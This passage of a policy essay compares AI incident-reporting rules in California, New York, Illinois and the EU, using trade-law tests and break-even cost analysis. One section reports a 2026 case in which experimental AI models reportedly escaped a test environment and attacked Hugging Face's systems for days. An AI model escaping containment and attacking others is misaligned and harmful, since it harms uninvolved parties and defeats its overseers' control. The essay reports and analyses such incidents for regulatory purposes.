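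Requiring a longer incident report could also improve safety. California, New York and Illinois ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Reports under the EU code also cover the chain of events and the harm to victims, and later a root cause analysis, with a final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Officials can learn much more from this than from a short description. The Commission's draft guidance also lists accountability as a purpose of reporting, and accountability depends more on a full report than on a fast one.

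Sending New York the four items that California has already received probably doesn't improve safety, because the information is the same and officials could forward it themselves. New York's office can already pass reports to other government bodies, and in the EU, national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident in a high-risk system. California and New York can also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, but neither can accept one made under the other's law. The federal rule has to be about as strict as the state's own, so one with a 15-day deadline could satisfy California but probably not New York.

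### The tests in trade law

WTO members have agreed to a version of this method. Their Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, bars technical rules that treat foreign products worse than similar domestic ones or that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting human health or safety. To show that a rule is unnecessarily restrictive, a complaining government normally points to a reasonably available alternative that restricts trade less and achieves the aim equally well.

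That comparison identifies friction without putting a price on safety, because it holds the level of safety constant. If the same rules applied to incident reports, accepting a copy of another government's report would be a strong alternative to requiring a new one. Replacing a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one would not be, because officials would get less warning. Governments may choose how much protection they want, so the test does not depend on whether the earlier warning is worth $200,000.

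AI falls partly outside this agreement. Sekine, a law professor, argues in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that a robot or self-driving car containing AI is a good, while AI that provides information over the internet is a service. Car navigation could be either, since drivers can buy a device or download an app. The EU regulates AI much like a product at home, but in trade disputes it sides with countries that want the services rules to apply to digital products.

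Those services rules, in the General Agreement on Trade in Services, are weaker. They also require technical standards to be no more burdensome than necessary, but only in sectors where a government has promised to open its market. Sekine thinks the AI Act's human oversight requirement could count as such a standard. If the Act broke one of the services rules, the EU could still defend it as necessary to protect public morals, public order, health, privacy or safety.

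Judges would then weigh the importance of the aim, how much the Act contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, and consider whether a less restrictive alternative was available. Sekine calls this the biggest hurdle, because the Act can keep a system off the market, so the EU would have to show that the Act contributes enough to its aim. He concludes that the Act could pass, but that governments need newer rules than an agreement signed in 1994. Unlike the comparison with an alternative, the weighing would require the EU to have some evidence of the harm its law prevents.

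### How much harm a rule must prevent

When nobody can estimate a rule's benefit, officials can calculate the benefit it would need in order to cover its cost. Economists call this break-even analysis. For a rule meant to prevent rare disasters, the formula is:

required fall in the yearly chance of a disaster = yearly cost of the rule ÷ damage from one disaster

Suppose ten developers pay the illustrative costs in the first table, and a disaster causes $1 billion of property damage, the threshold in the California and New York laws.

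| What the ten developers pay for | Yearly cost | Required fall in the yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The whole New York law, with no other rule | $27.1 million | 2.71 percentage points |
| Reporting within 72 hours instead of 15 days | $2 million | 0.2 percentage points |
| A second copy of each report | $100,000 | 0.01 percentage points |

The deadline would have to prevent one such disaster every 500 years to cover its cost. Whether that is plausible depends on how likely the disaster already is. If the yearly chance were 5 per cent, faster reports would have to remove a twenty-fifth of that risk. If it were 0.1 per cent, even removing all of it would not be enough. The second copy would have to prevent the fewest disasters, but it would probably still fail to cover its cost because it prevents nothing.

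Officials need to test each part of a law separately. If the New York law as a whole cut the yearly chance by 3 points, it would pass the test even with the useless copy included. They should also count only the harm a rule prevents beyond what existing rules prevent. New York's reporting rule adds less now that California has one.

The answer also depends on how large a disaster officials expect and whose losses they count. If the typical disaster did $10 billion of damage, the deadline would need to lower the yearly chance of one by only 0.02 percentage points. If a tenth of a $1 billion loss fell on New Yorkers, a legislature that counted only local losses would need the chance to fall by 2 points instead of 0.2. Every jurisdiction could then reject a rule that would easily pay for itself if they added their losses together.

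### Evidence about harm from AI

Researchers have cancer studies for aflatoxin and crash records for cars, but few comparable records for frontier AI. The laws may produce some, since California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed starting in January 2027, and New York must do so starting in January 2028. Severe incidents should be rare, so the summaries may contain too few to show whether a rule works. Less serious events are more common, and the EU code asks developers to report patterns in them, including near misses, which could have caused a serious incident but didn't. To learn much about disasters from these reports, researchers would need to know how often similar situations end in one.

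A 2026 case shows that AI can harm people who have bought nothing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The models were not on sale, so the harm could not have appeared in any price or trade figure.

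According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Reporting deadlines start only when a developer knows of or suspects an incident, so neither a 72-hour nor a 15-day deadline would have given anyone an earlier warning, though better monitoring might have.

California's and New York's definitions may not cover the attack, since it apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The EU code specifically includes cyberattacks, if it covers the model. In this case the difference between definitions could matter far more than the 12 days between deadlines, but a list of deadlines would not show it.

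A researcher could ask Hugging Face what the attack cost in repairs and staff time and use the answer as one data point in a break-even calculation, though it would be a limited and uncertain guide to the cost of a disaster. California's complaint also relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. If the threat of such lawsuits already makes developers more careful, researchers should credit an AI safety law only with the additional harm it prevents.

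Some harms would never produce an incident report. Sweden's National Board of Trade argues in *Collective AI risks fall outside EU regulation* (2026) that EU rules mainly address technical risks and harm to individuals, and miss the gradual effects of many lawful systems on behaviour, competition and markets. A count of incidents would therefore understate the harm from AI, but not the benefit of the current rules, which aren't designed to prevent those effects.

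### One rule or several

Governments can reduce friction in at least three ways, and some preserve safety better than others. If they harmonise, the effect on safety depends on whose rule they copy. When New York legislators amended the RAISE Act, they cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's, but kept their own 72-hour deadline. Illinois then adopted New York's deadline rather than California's.

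Some costs of divergence remain even when states adopt the same rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois asks for the same kind of report as the other two states, but a developer still has to send it to Illinois separately.

Mutual recognition would remove the extra copies. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), by the law student Aryan Sharma, recommends it where countries' main requirements match but their procedures differ, and cites the EU's recognition of some foreign privacy laws as adequate. Where the requirements don't match, mutual recognition lets companies choose the weaker one. If New York accepted California's reports, its deadline would in practice lengthen to 15 days. One-way recognition, with California accepting New York's reports, would remove friction without reducing safety.

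Shared testing leaves each government free to set its own pass mark. If a test costs $5 million and three governments each require it, accepting one set of results saves the developer $10 million. The EU code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure for similar reasons. But a second test is friction only if it would miss the same faults as the first. If two independent tests each miss 20 per cent of dangerous faults, 4 per cent get past both, whereas running one test twice would still miss close to 20 per cent.

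Common technical standards could make all three approaches easier by turning broad legal duties into benchmarks that companies can meet. Sharma warns that such standards work less well for matters like fairness and fundamental rights, which depend on context.

Some people think governments should keep their rules different, even at some cost, partly because the differences work as experiments. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could try out a new policy without putting the rest of the country at risk. If California and New York keep different deadlines, officials may learn which works better.

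This experiment is hard to run with AI. A developer that operates in both states can file both reports within 72 hours, so California would receive them as quickly as New York, leaving nothing to compare. Brandeis's condition may not hold either, since a model that escapes control in a lax state can damage computers anywhere. The experiment is also expensive for smaller companies, and the WTO expects fragmented AI rules to affect their trade opportunities in particular.

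A stronger argument for divergence is that it insures against a flawed rule. If every government adopted the same rule, no other rule would catch what it missed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while California's and New York's laws start at 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face the EU's rules for the most advanced models, but neither state's. If models of that size turned out to be dangerous, the world would be safer because the EU had set a lower threshold.

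Supporters of a single rule could argue for reviewing it regularly instead. California's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, and warned that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold might soon cover hundreds of models instead of only the most advanced. Reviews would correct mistakes that officials notice, but officials who all relied on the same tests and advice could all miss the same mistake.

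Reviewing a rule takes time, so it can't fully replace the insurance of having a second rule already in force when the first one fails. Differences in which models a law covers, or in how regulators test them, can therefore be worth some extra cost. The same argument doesn't justify different forms or filing systems, because filing four copies of a report doesn't make an error in the safety test easier to detect.
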